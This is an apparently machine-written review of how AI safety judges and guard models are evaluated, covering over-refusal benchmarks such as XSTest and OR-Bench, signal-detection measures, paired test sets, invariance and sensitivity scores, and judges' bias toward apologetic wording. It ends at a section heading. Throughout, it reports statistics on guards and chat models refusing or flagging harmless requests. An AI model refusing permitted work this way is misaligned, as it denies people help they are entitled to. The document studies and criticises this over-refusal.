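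Writing prompts by hand limits the size of a test, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a language model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless requests that a model might still refuse. Three other language models then voted on whether the rewritten requests were safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 that passed, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. It also includes 600 harmful requests to detect models that answer everything.

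Cui and colleagues gave up two features of XSTest to make OR-Bench larger. The harmful requests in OR-Bench are not one-to-one contrasts of the harmless ones, and a panel of language models decided by majority vote which requests were harmless. Cui and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus off the panel because it was too conservative and agreed less with the other models. They estimate that at most about 1.8 percent of the accepted requests are harmful. But 1.8 percent of 80,000 is more than 1,400 requests, which is more than the hard subset contains. The hard subset consists of requests that several models refused, and selecting them this way would tend to pick out the harmful ones, so some of the over-refusal it records may be correct refusal.

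### Telling a stricter judge from a more discerning one

If one judge flags fewer harmless requests than another, it may be better at recognising harm or merely more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates the two. It supposes that a judge gives each request some internal score for harm and flags the request if the score exceeds a cutoff. The hit rate is another name for recall, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the judge flags. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

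d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The first quantity, d-prime (d′), is the distance between the judge's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. It is 0 if the judge cannot tell them apart. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative if the judge flags requests readily and positive if it flags them sparingly.

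A judge with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The table compares this judge with two possible replacements.

| Illustrative figures | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Stricter judge | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| More discerning judge | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

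The stricter judge flags more harmful requests than any other judge, so it would rank first on a test containing only harmful requests. But it separates harmful requests from harmless ones no better than the original judge does, and lowering the original judge's cutoff would have given almost the same result.

A high d′ does not by itself show that a judge detects harm. The keyword rule in the earlier example has a d′ of 2.93 when harmful requests are compared with ordinary ones, and 0 when they are compared with matched ones. d′ measures how well a judge separates two particular sets of requests, so it can reveal a reliance on keywords only if both sets contain them. The formulas also assume that the scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal spread, which is rarely checked for safety judges.

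Much of the variation among chat models appears to come from differences in criterion, meaning how readily they refuse. Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). A model that scores well on a benchmark that rewards refusal therefore often scores badly on OR-Bench.

### Recent guard models on these sets

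Some recent guard models classify XSTest prompts well. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces Arbiter, which writes out a case for a safe reading and a case for an unsafe reading before classifying a prompt. Arbiter flagged 4.8 percent of the safe prompts and had an F1 of 95.57 percent, which corresponds to flagging 12 of the 250 safe prompts and 194 of the 200 unsafe ones. That gives a d′ of about 3.5 and a c of about −0.1, so the low false-alarm rate does not come from a high threshold for flagging. A later guard, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), makes the same comparison without writing it out and reportedly flags even fewer safe prompts. Both results come from the guards' own developers.

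Other reports are harder to interpret because they give only F1. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small prompt classifier has an F1 of 92.91 on XSTest, higher than Meta's much larger Llama Guard 2 and 3, and concludes that the classifier does not rely on superficial word cues. If F1 refers to the unsafe prompts, a guard could get this score either by catching all of them and flagging 12 percent of the safe ones, or by flagging no safe prompts and missing 13 percent of the unsafe ones.

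There is also direct evidence of keyword shortcuts in current guards. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed XSTest prompts to guard models a little at a time, from left to right, and recorded how the estimated probability of harm changed. For a request about a fictional character's credit card, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving the phrase could reverse it, even though the request's meaning does not depend on the phrase's position. Lek and colleagues use this example to motivate their own guard, so it shows that the shortcut exists but not how common it is.

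Results outside XSTest are worse. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter guard model screened requests to a chat model. Either the guard or the chat model rejected 26 of 100 harmless requests matched to harmful ones, and 35 percent of 400 requests from OR-Bench. Without a guard, the chat model refused 8 of the 100 matched requests, so the guard must have blocked at least 18 of them.

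Guard models also differ widely in strictness. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 of them on prompts, AI models' written reasoning and final responses. At all three stages, Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. In signal detection terms, their criterion c is negative. TRACE does not use matched pairs, so it cannot show whether particular words caused the false alarms.

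Researchers sometimes omit XSTest's unsafe prompts, which are needed to tell whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or is just more or less strict. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to train chat models to refuse more selectively, reports over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts but leaves out the 200 unsafe contrasts. A model that never refused would get a perfect score on that measure. The study does report results for both safe and unsafe prompts on its own set of pairs, which has 1,539 prompts of each kind. In both cases, the study tests a chat model and uses a guard model to decide which responses count as refusals.

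### Instructions mainly shift the criterion

A common way to make a system safer is to tell it to be careful. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) examined what such instructions change. They gave 13 chat models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, and calculated d′ and c from the refusals. The requests came from XSTest and from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

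The kind of prompt had a much larger effect on c than on d′, accounting for 29 percent of the variance in c that other factors left unexplained but only 8 percent for d′. Average c fell from 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. Making the instructions more explicit lowered average c from 0.51 to 0.36 without reliably changing d′. The choice of model had a very large effect on both.

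The hand-labelled results in XSTest agree with this finding for Llama 2 but not for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Counting only full refusals, removing Llama 2's system prompt moved c from −1.1 to −0.4 and barely changed d′, which went from 2.9 to 3.0. Adding a safety prompt to the Mistral model moved c from 1.6 to 0.1 but also raised d′ from 1.7 to 2.5. Evidently, instructions can help a model with little safety training distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

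The exact values in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study warrant caution. A small language model classified the responses, and a human rater who checked 105 of the final labels agreed with only 72. The three most capable models received only 28 to 30 XSTest prompts each. For the other ten models, two thirds of the harmful requests came from HarmBench and had no harmless counterpart, so part of their d′ may reflect differences in vocabulary.

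The study tested chat models, not judges. A prompted language-model judge also works from written instructions, so a stricter rubric might make it flag more without making it better at distinguishing harmful from harmless. This is a plausible extension of the finding, but it needs to be tested by measuring the same judge's hit and false-alarm rates under several rubrics.

### Pairs as a remedy

If a judge learned a shortcut from unbalanced data, training on pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests should make the shortcut useless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that Astroware AI trained this way to screen requests. The company defined 2,940 narrow subcategories of request and gave every harmful one a harmless counterpart. The counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but has a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical, journalistic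 or clinical work. Language models then wrote requests for both sides, including 155,769 for the harmless counterparts.

The developers also applied the same disguises, such as role-play framing and unusual text encodings, to harmful and harmless requests, so that a disguise would not predict the label. They kept each pair together when they split the data into training and test sets. If a harmful request were in the training set and its harmless counterpart in the test set, a good score might partly reflect recognition of the topic.

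In the developers' own tests, the smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open guard. It wrongly flags 4.3 percent of harmless requests. These results do not show how much the pairs contributed, because the developers did not train the same model without them. The seven benchmarks do not include XSTest or OR-Bench, but they do include HarmBench, where a judge that flags everything gets a perfect score.

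Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, constructed pairs of images instead. They started with images that violated a written safety policy. A language model wrote an instruction to remove only the offending feature, such as a weapon, and an image-editing model made the change. A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions to check that everything else had stayed the same. This check rejected 72 percent of the edits, and human reviewers rejected 23 percent of the rest. The final set has 1,510 pairs intended to differ only in the safety-relevant feature.

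Eight vision-language models then acted as judges, with the policy in their prompt. Their accuracy on the pairs ranged from 58 to 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All eight did better on unpaired images from the original collection, although one improved by only 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 39 percent of the unsafe images in the pairs, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 13 percent of the safe ones. Its d′ was therefore about 0.85, down from 1.19 on the unpaired images, which means it was less able to tell safe images from unsafe ones when they were closely matched. Its c was positive on both sets, which means it was reluctant to flag images in either.

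Pairs also allow a more specific diagnosis than overall accuracy. The most common error was calling both images safe, followed by calling both unsafe. In either case, the difference between the images did not change the verdict. Helbling and colleagues also report that adding pairs to the training data helped small guard models learn from fewer examples.

### Where pairs fall short

Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones removes only the shortcuts that developers anticipate. HaloGuard's developers balanced vocabulary carefully, but in an early version they translated only the harmful requests into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Translating the harmless requests too only partly solved the problem. In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 68.5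 percent of harmless requests in Indian languages and 62.7 percent in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1 percent in English. The developers attribute this to limited training coverage in those languages.

SafetyPairs may contain a similar unintended cue. Helbling and colleagues always edited an unsafe image into a safe one, because this gave more realistic results than the reverse. As a result, all of the safe images but none of the unsafe ones have passed through an editing model. A judge trained on the pairs could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. Editing the unsafe images too, in ways unrelated to what makes them unsafe, would guard against this.

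Paired requests that share an alarming word still differ in their other words. A slightly longer word list could tell "kill a person" from "kill a Python process" by counting "Python" as a sign of safety. HaloGuard's harmless twins might similarly train a guard to associate a scholarly or journalistic tone with safety. The developers tried to prevent this by giving harmful requests educational pretexts too, but without a test aimed at tone, it is unclear how well that worked.

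Published pairs can also end up in training data. HaloGuard's list of sources includes about 21,000 records from XSTest, which has only 450 prompts, so most of the records are presumably variants. The HaloGuard report gives no XSTest score, and such a score would be hard to interpret. By 2024, Cui and colleagues found XSTest too easy for leading chat models, noting that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the safe prompts properly. Better understanding could explain that, but so could training on XSTest or similar material. Only pairs that a judge's developers have not seen can show which explanation is right.

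A more basic difficulty is that the same words can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. Cui and colleagues expect a model to answer a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, but a shoplifter could send the same message. HaloGuard's developers describe their pairs as differing in intent, but a judge of requests has access only to the purpose the user states. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably have a model refuse some harmless requests for this reason. If a model always helped to stage a massacre for a television show, anyone could get that help by claiming to be making a show.

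Definitions of harm also differ. HaloGuard's developers reviewed requests that benchmarks had labelled harmful but their guard had allowed, and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 77 percent of cases. One example was a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". The developers applied their own policy, so the figure is weak evidence that their guard was right. But it shows that a false-alarm rate depends on whose definition of harm was used to label the requests. Two judges with different rates may be following different policies equally well.

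## Testing whether a verdict changes when the content does

Paired requests show whether a judge can tell harmful from harmless when the alarming words are the same. A more general test edits one text in two ways. One edit changes only the wording and should leave the verdict the same, while the other changes the property the judge is supposed to assess and should change the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* defines a pair of scores based on this test and reports them for seven language-model judges. The property was overclaiming, meaning that a scientific statement goes further than its evidence. The same method can be used on judges of harm, but their scores may differ.

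### Invariance and construct sensitivity

An edit is construct-preserving if it leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and construct-changing if it doesn't. The same edit can be either, depending on the criterion. Rewriting a reply in a ruder tone preserves the construct if the criterion is physical danger but changes it if the criterion is politeness. The size of the edit is irrelevant, since replacing "some" with "all" can change the correct verdict and a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged.

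The two scores are:

S (invariance) = the share of construct-preserving edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same

R (construct sensitivity) = the share of construct-changing edits after which the judge's verdict changes

A perfect judge scores 1 on both. The table gives invented examples of what the edits might look like for a safety judge. In these examples, advice is harmful if following it could lead to an overdose.

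| Version | Text | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Adults can take one or two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four to six hours, up to eight tablets in 24 hours. | Harmless |
| Wording edit | The adult dose of paracetamol is one or two 500 mg tablets at intervals of four to six hours. The maximum in 24 hours is eight tablets. | Harmless |
| Content edit | Adults can take one or two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four to six hours. | Harmful |

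Someone who followed the last version and took two tablets every four hours would take 12 in a day, 50% more than the limit. The edit adds no alarming words and does not change the tone, so a judge that relied on either would rate all three versions harmless. It would pass the invariance test but fail the sensitivity test.

Neither score constrains the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The preprint proves that every combination in between is also possible by imagining a judge that changes its verdict at rates that can be set separately for wording edits and content edits. Such a judge would have to distinguish the two kinds of edit, so the proof shows only what is logically possible, not how S and R vary together in real judges. It still shows that however often a judge's verdict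 stays the same after rewording, reformatting or padding, those results cannot establish that the verdict would change when the content does.

Some judges come close to giving every response the same verdict. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of safety judges in Chinese, found that the guard model PolyGuard labelled between 98.66 and 99.95 percent of safe responses unsafe when the request used one of three role-play templates. It also caught nearly all the unsafe responses on those templates, but only because it flagged almost everything.

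Averaging the two scores would conceal such failures. The constant judge and the judge that always flips both average 0.5, and so does a judge that changes its verdict at random after 30 percent of edits (S = 0.70, R = 0.30). When S and R add up to 1, the judge is no more likely to change its verdict after a content edit than after a wording edit.

R also counts a change from right to wrong as a success. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), which tests models on pairs of harmful and minimally edited harmless examples, therefore reports both how often the verdicts on a pair differ and how often both are correct. The difference between these rates is the share of pairs on which the model judged the harmful example harmless and the harmless one harmful.

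### Why judges need comparing at the same invariance

If a judge returns a graded score, an evaluator chooses the cutoff that turns scores into verdicts, and moving the cutoff changes both S and R. The resulting curve is the judge's validity frontier, in the preprint's terms. In signal detection theory, R corresponds to the hit rate for detecting a change in content, and 1 − S corresponds to the false-alarm rate.

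Comparing R at each judge's usual cutoff can therefore favour the worse judge. For example, a judge that changes its verdicts at random, with S = 0.50 and R = 0.50, would have a higher R than a judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35. At a different cutoff, the second judge might reach S = 0.75 and R = 0.70, beating the first on both scores. The preprint recommends comparing whole frontiers, or comparing R among judges with the same S.

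In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 1,884 edits that lowered the quality of an answer and 516 that should not have affected its score. They then had GPT-4-Turbo score the answers under several prompts. With a grading rubric added to the basic prompt, the share of factual errors that changed the score fell from 46 to 27 percent. The share also fell for errors of writing, reasoning and instruction-following, and the researchers concluded that simpler prompts worked better.

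But the rubric also raised S from 0.71 to 0.96. For factual errors, it raised d′, which measures how well a judge separates two sets of items, from about 0.5 to 1.1, and d′ also rose for the other three kinds of error. So the rubric seems to have made the model more reluctant to change its score but better at changing it for a good reason. The comparisons for all four kinds of error use the same set of harmless edits, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

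### Seven judges and overclaiming

The judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* came from seven developers. The preprint describes a study of four domains, but its results tables pool them. Each test started from a scientific sentence that matched its evidence, and a language model then made one edit.

Four of the seven kinds of content edit widened the claim's scope by extending it to a larger population or a neighbouring field, strengthening a quantifier, or restating a single observation as a general truth. The other three increased the claim's strength by removing a hedge such as "may", removing the conditions under which the effect had appeared, or adding an intensifier such as "substantially". Five kinds of wording edit changed the formatting, register or clause order, padded the sentence, or added a phrase that renamed something already in it.

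Three paid annotators decided which edits ought to change the verdict, because if a language model had decided, the experiment would have measured agreement between models. The annotators saw both sentences in random order, along with the evidence, without knowing which was the edit, and had to quote the words that went too far. The models that wrote the edits, the models that checked them and the judges came from separate model families.

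People were needed because a test set filtered by the checking model would have contained only changes that a language model could already detect. An early version of the procedure required the model to agree that an edit had made the claim broader. The model rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed its other checks. Each time, it identified the change but classified it as unimportant.

The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed 85.2 percent of the time on average. A majority confirmed the intended direction for 246 of the 288 content edits. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any kind of edit with agreement below 75 percent, which excluded padding and renaming. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", had added a claim, and one annotator consistently held that naming a thing more precisely changes the sentence's meaning. S is therefore based on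 96 edits to formatting, register and clause order. It leaves out length, one of the surface features best known to affect judges' verdicts, so the true invariance may be lower.

The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cutoff that kept S at 0.90 or above. In the table, d′ is calculated from S and R.

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
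| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.7 |
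| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of wording edits and changed it after 31.9 percent of content edits. A judge that changed its verdict at random, at the same rate as these judges did after wording edits, would have changed it after 5.5 percent of content edits, so these judges were responding to the content. They still missed about two thirds of the content changes that a majority of annotators had confirmed.

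The ranking of the judges is less certain than their average. The judges are only roughly matched on S, which ranges from 0.906 to 0.979, and those with the lowest R tend to have the highest S. Ranking by d′ instead puts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite slightly ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash last. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable judge, giving the same grade to the same item only 41 percent of the time.

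There is no human score to compare with the 0.319. The annotators compared the two sentences side by side, while the judges appear to have graded each sentence separately, which makes a small change harder to detect. People working under the judges' conditions, at the same S, would also miss some of the edits. Requiring a high S lowers R for any imperfect judge. A judge may also have lowered its grade after an edit without crossing the cutoff, and R does not count that as a detected change.

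### Scope and strength

The judges changed their verdict after 38.3 percent of scope edits and 26.2 percent of strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. All seven judges changed their verdict more often after scope edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the gap was only 0.3 points. The researchers had said beforehand that they would treat a gap below 10 points as a refutation. The observed gap is above that threshold, but the interval from resampling the items runs from 5.2 to 18.9 points, so the true gap could be below it.

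Smaller strength edits do not seem to explain the gap. Among the edits that survived annotation, the median change in length was 5.0 percent for scope and 5.3 percent for strength. The gap also remained when the researchers analyzed edits that lengthened the sentence separately from those that shortened it.

Detection rates for scope edits and strength edits overlap a good deal. Judges detected 37.9 percent of removed conditions, a strength edit, but only 29.9 percent of widened populations, a scope edit. A different grouping that the researchers tried afterwards explained 50 percent of the variation among the seven kinds of edit, compared with 40 percent for scope and strength. It is clearer that judges miss some kinds of edit much more often than others, since they noticed 44.5 percent of strengthened quantifiers but only 21.0 percent of removed hedges.

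Removing a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is missing. Dangerous advice can read the same way, as in the paracetamol example, where the harm comes from an omitted limit. The overclaiming results don't show whether safety judges miss omissions like this at a similar rate, which would be worth knowing.

### Labels that surface form can predict

Judges miss many changes in content, yet they agree well with human labels. The preprint's explanation is that many labels can be predicted from surface form, so a judge can agree with them without assessing the content.

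The researchers tested this with three deliberately limited predictors. One used only the length of the response. Another used ten simple counts, such as digits, punctuation and hedging words. The last used short strings of characters. None was given the evidence or any representation of sentence structure. The researchers trained them on public collections of response pairs, each labeled to show which response is better, so guessing is right half the time.

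The best surface predictor matched 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4 percent of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7 percent in RM-Bench. The abstract gives this range, 55 to 67 percent, for five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses and so has no paired result. On those ratings, the predictors did little better than chance (kappa = 0.068).

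RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove a surface cue. According to the preprint, its designers required the better response to be no longer than the worse one, so that judges would not benefit from preferring long answers. In the released data, the better response was longer in 40.3 percent of pairs, but always choosing the shorter answer is correct 59.7 percent of the time, so the benchmark favours judges biased towards brevity. RM-Bench came closest to chance, probably because its designers wrote every response in several styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label.

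A judge that agrees with 80 percent of MT-Bench's votes is right on 800 of every 1,000 pairs, while the surface predictor is right on 674. The judge could be right on all 674 of those pairs and only 126 of the other 326, which is 39 percent and worse than guessing. It could also be right on 80 percent of each group. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to report agreement separately for the pairs that the surface predictor gets wrong.

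The preprint proposes a summary figure called validation power, defined as people's agreement with the labels minus the best surface predictor's agreement with them. When validation power is near zero, a judge's agreement with the labels can't show whether the judge assesses the content. The results table reports the surface predictor's agreement but not people's, so the validation power of the public sets remains unknown.

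A label that can be predicted from surface form isn't necessarily wrong, and a judge that agrees with it may have read the content. The character strings also capture some vocabulary, since a five-letter string can be a whole word. The researchers had expected labels assigned by how a response was produced to be easier to predict than human votes, but MT-Bench's human votes were the easiest of all. They acknowledge that people may prefer certain surface features. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react to reworded instructions, found that annotators in its preference data chose the longer response in about 70 percent of usable comparisons. If length is part of what people like, a judge that uses it predicts their preferences correctly, but those preferences are then a poor measure of accuracy or safety.

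All of these sets contain general preferences between answers. Running the same predictors on collections built to validate harm judges would take little effort and could show how well surface form predicts the labels there.

### Parts not run, and earlier tests of the same kind

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* makes some claims that go beyond its experiments. Peters and Chin-Yee had reported that asking a model to be accurate makes it overgeneralise more when summarising research. The preprint's abstract and conclusion state as a finding that this happens because pressure for accuracy narrows the scope of claims while raising their strength. The researchers measured neither effect, and the values in an appendix, −0.09 for scope and +0.14 for strength, are predictions.

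The conclusion also says that the experiments include majority voting over repeated runs and panels of several judges, two standard ways of making verdicts more consistent, but an appendix lists both as not yet run. The proof of independence shows that these methods could raise S without raising R, but this has not been tested. The researchers also did not measure how much a judge's accuracy is overstated when the labels can be predicted from surface form, which would have required a second round of annotation. These gaps do not affect the S and R figures.

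The researchers' claim to novelty is too strong. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured whether judges change their verdict when the construct changes. They credit the underlying distinction to *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. It includes invariance tests, where an edit should not change the output, and directional expectation tests, where an edit should change the output in a particular way. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed groups of very similar examples with different correct labels, and gave a model credit only if it labeled every example in the group correctly.

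Both papers tested models that perform tasks, but others soon applied the idea to judges. HateCheck used contrasting hateful and non-hateful examples to test classifiers that output safety verdicts, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended these contrasts to ten languages. Doddapaneni and colleagues then used both kinds of edit to test language-model evaluators, and had people check whether each edit deserved a lower score. The preprint claims to be the first to do something very close to this, but it does not cite that paper. The preprint's more original contributions are the comparison at matched invariance, the blinded annotation and the separation of scope from strength.

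Scoring pairs jointly added almost nothing to scoring each text separately in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which examined language models on published pairs of original and edited texts. The share of pairs on which a model got both members right was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of its accuracy on the originals and its accuracy on the edits. On one set of edited reviews, for example, a DeepSeek model was right on 95.5 percent of one side and 92.0 percent of the other, which predicts 87.9 percent for both, and the actual figure was 87.7 percent. The edited texts are still needed to measure accuracy on that side.

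### The test applied to safety verdicts

No published study appears to have measured both S and R for safety judges and compared the judges at the same S. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It presents software from the RAND Corporation that edits responses and checks a judge's verdicts on them. Some edits reverse the correct label while keeping the topic and structure, and others change only layout, phrasing or length. The team used it to test four judges on material from three safety benchmarks.

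| Mean accuracy of four judges | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 68% | 83% |
| Paraphrased | 72% | 58% |
| Correct label reversed | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues compared each verdict with the intended label, not with the judge's own verdict on the original, so these figures are not S and R. A judge that gave the same wrong verdict on the original and the paraphrase would count as failing, even though its verdict did not change. The 68 percent for exact copies in HarmBench suggests that many of the failures on paraphrases were not caused by paraphrasing. Insensitive judges could explain the drop from 83 to 50 percent in FORTRESS, but so could faulty edits.

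Faulty edits are a particular risk here because the model that writes them has usually had safety training. In the third benchmark, which uses records of AI agents at work, GPT-4o was supposed to insert violations into 16 records, but reviewers had to correct 14 of them. Dev and colleagues attribute most of these failures to GPT-4o's safeguards. After the corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges detected 14 each. Samples of 10 to 16 items per benchmark are too small to rank the judges.

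Other studies of safety judges measure either sensitivity or invariance, not both, and more of them measure invariance. Helbling and colleagues used image pairs to measure sensitivity. For invariance, *Know Thy Judge* (2025) re-tested four open safety judges after stylistic changes, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compared verdicts across translations and paraphrases.

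How often a guard model changes its verdict when a text is paraphrased depends heavily on which texts the evaluator chooses. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested this on six guard models. Verdicts changed in less than 1 percent of cases when the model had confidently rated the original text safe, and in 36 to 75 percent when it had confidently rated it unsafe. A test set made up mostly of safe texts would hide this instability almost completely.

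S also depends on which cues the edits touch. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to block steps an AI agent was about to take. It blocked 74 percent of the safe steps whose text contained a particular marker and 0.4 percent of those without it. The marked steps also differed in other ways, so the researchers edited the cues directly and used a formatting change as a placebo. The cue edits still changed the model's decisions more than the placebo did. The same model had the highest R in the overclaiming study, with an S of 0.917 on edits to formatting, register and clause order.

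Choosing the content edit for a safety judge takes equal care, because the edit must change how harmful the response is without changing the usual proxies for harm. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example of a pair that changes both. The original response supplies illegal instructions, and the edited one refuses the request and offers advice on personal safety. The edit changes the correct verdict but also adds a refusal, so a judge that recognised only refusal wording would get both responses right.

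## Apologies and refusal wording taken as signs of safety

When an AI system refuses a harmful request, its response usually includes an apology and a statement that it cannot help. This wording appears in harmless responses so regularly that a judge could base its verdict mostly on the wording and little on the rest of the text. Researchers have tested for this by adding such wording to responses without changing their other content. They have also counted how often refusals and harmless labels occur together in guard models' training data.

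### Eleven judges and an added apology

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested eleven language models as judges of which of two responses was safer. The judges included larger and smaller models from each of five families, and newer models have since replaced them. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several chat models answered the prompts, producing 2,303 pairs of responses. For each pair, the judge chose one response or called a tie.

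The researchers then altered the responses in ways meant to leave their safety unchanged. One alteration added an apology declining the request but kept the original answer in full. Others cited a made-up source, added a closing offer of further help, or rephrased the response at greater length. The researchers also swapped the order of the two responses.

In the first test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of it, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the altered copy minus the percentage in which it preferred the original, averaged over both orders of presentation. It is 0 for a judge with no overall preference and 100 for one that always prefers the altered copy.

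The second test is closer to how evaluators use judges. The researchers took pairs of responses from two chat models and recorded each model's win rate, which is how often the judge preferred its responses. They then altered all of one model's responses and measured the change in its win rate.

| Judge | Preference for the copy with an apology | Win-rate change from an apology (points) | Agreement with people | Verdicts changed on a rerun |
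|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 69% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% | 0.7% |
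| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% | 1.6% |

### What the 98 percent measures

The study's best-known result is that apologetic wording alone can skew a judge's preferences by up to 98 percent. The figure is for GPT-4 Turbo in the first test, where the detailed results give it a score of 97. A score of 97 means the judge called the copy with the apology safer in 97 to 98.5 percent of comparisons between otherwise identical texts.

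*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes apologies as flipping safety preferences by up to 98 percent. This does not mean that an apology reverses 98 percent of safety verdicts, because the first test had no earlier preference to flip. When the responses came from different models, an apology changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15 points.

The first test gives larger numbers because its score records which text the judge prefers, not how strongly. Even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison between texts with the same content, but it will often be too weak to matter when one response is plainly more harmful. A shift of 15 percentage points can still reverse a ranking, for example by raising a model's win rate from 45 to 60 percent when the model has only become more apologetic.

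Both tests assume that the apology doesn't affect safety, but a response that expresses disapproval is arguably slightly safer than one that doesn't. The judges' instructions may have encouraged this view, because they included a worked example in which the safer response condemned the idea behind the question. People labelled only the original pairs, so the judges' scores on the altered pairs can't be compared with human scores. But the apology neither removed nor corrected any of the harmful content, so a near-unanimous preference for it is hard to justify.

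Longer phrasing had much less effect. In the first test, the judges' scores for the longer copy ranged from −25 to 8, and several judges preferred the shorter version. In the second test, no win rate changed by more than about 2 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that earlier studies of length bias had often changed the content along with the length, which may explain why those studies found a stronger preference for long answers.

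Response order affected win rates even more than apologies did, by up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. An evaluator can largely cancel this effect by running each comparison in both orders. Apologies have no equally simple remedy, because the responses being evaluated contain them and some models apologise more than others.

### Consistency, human agreement and size

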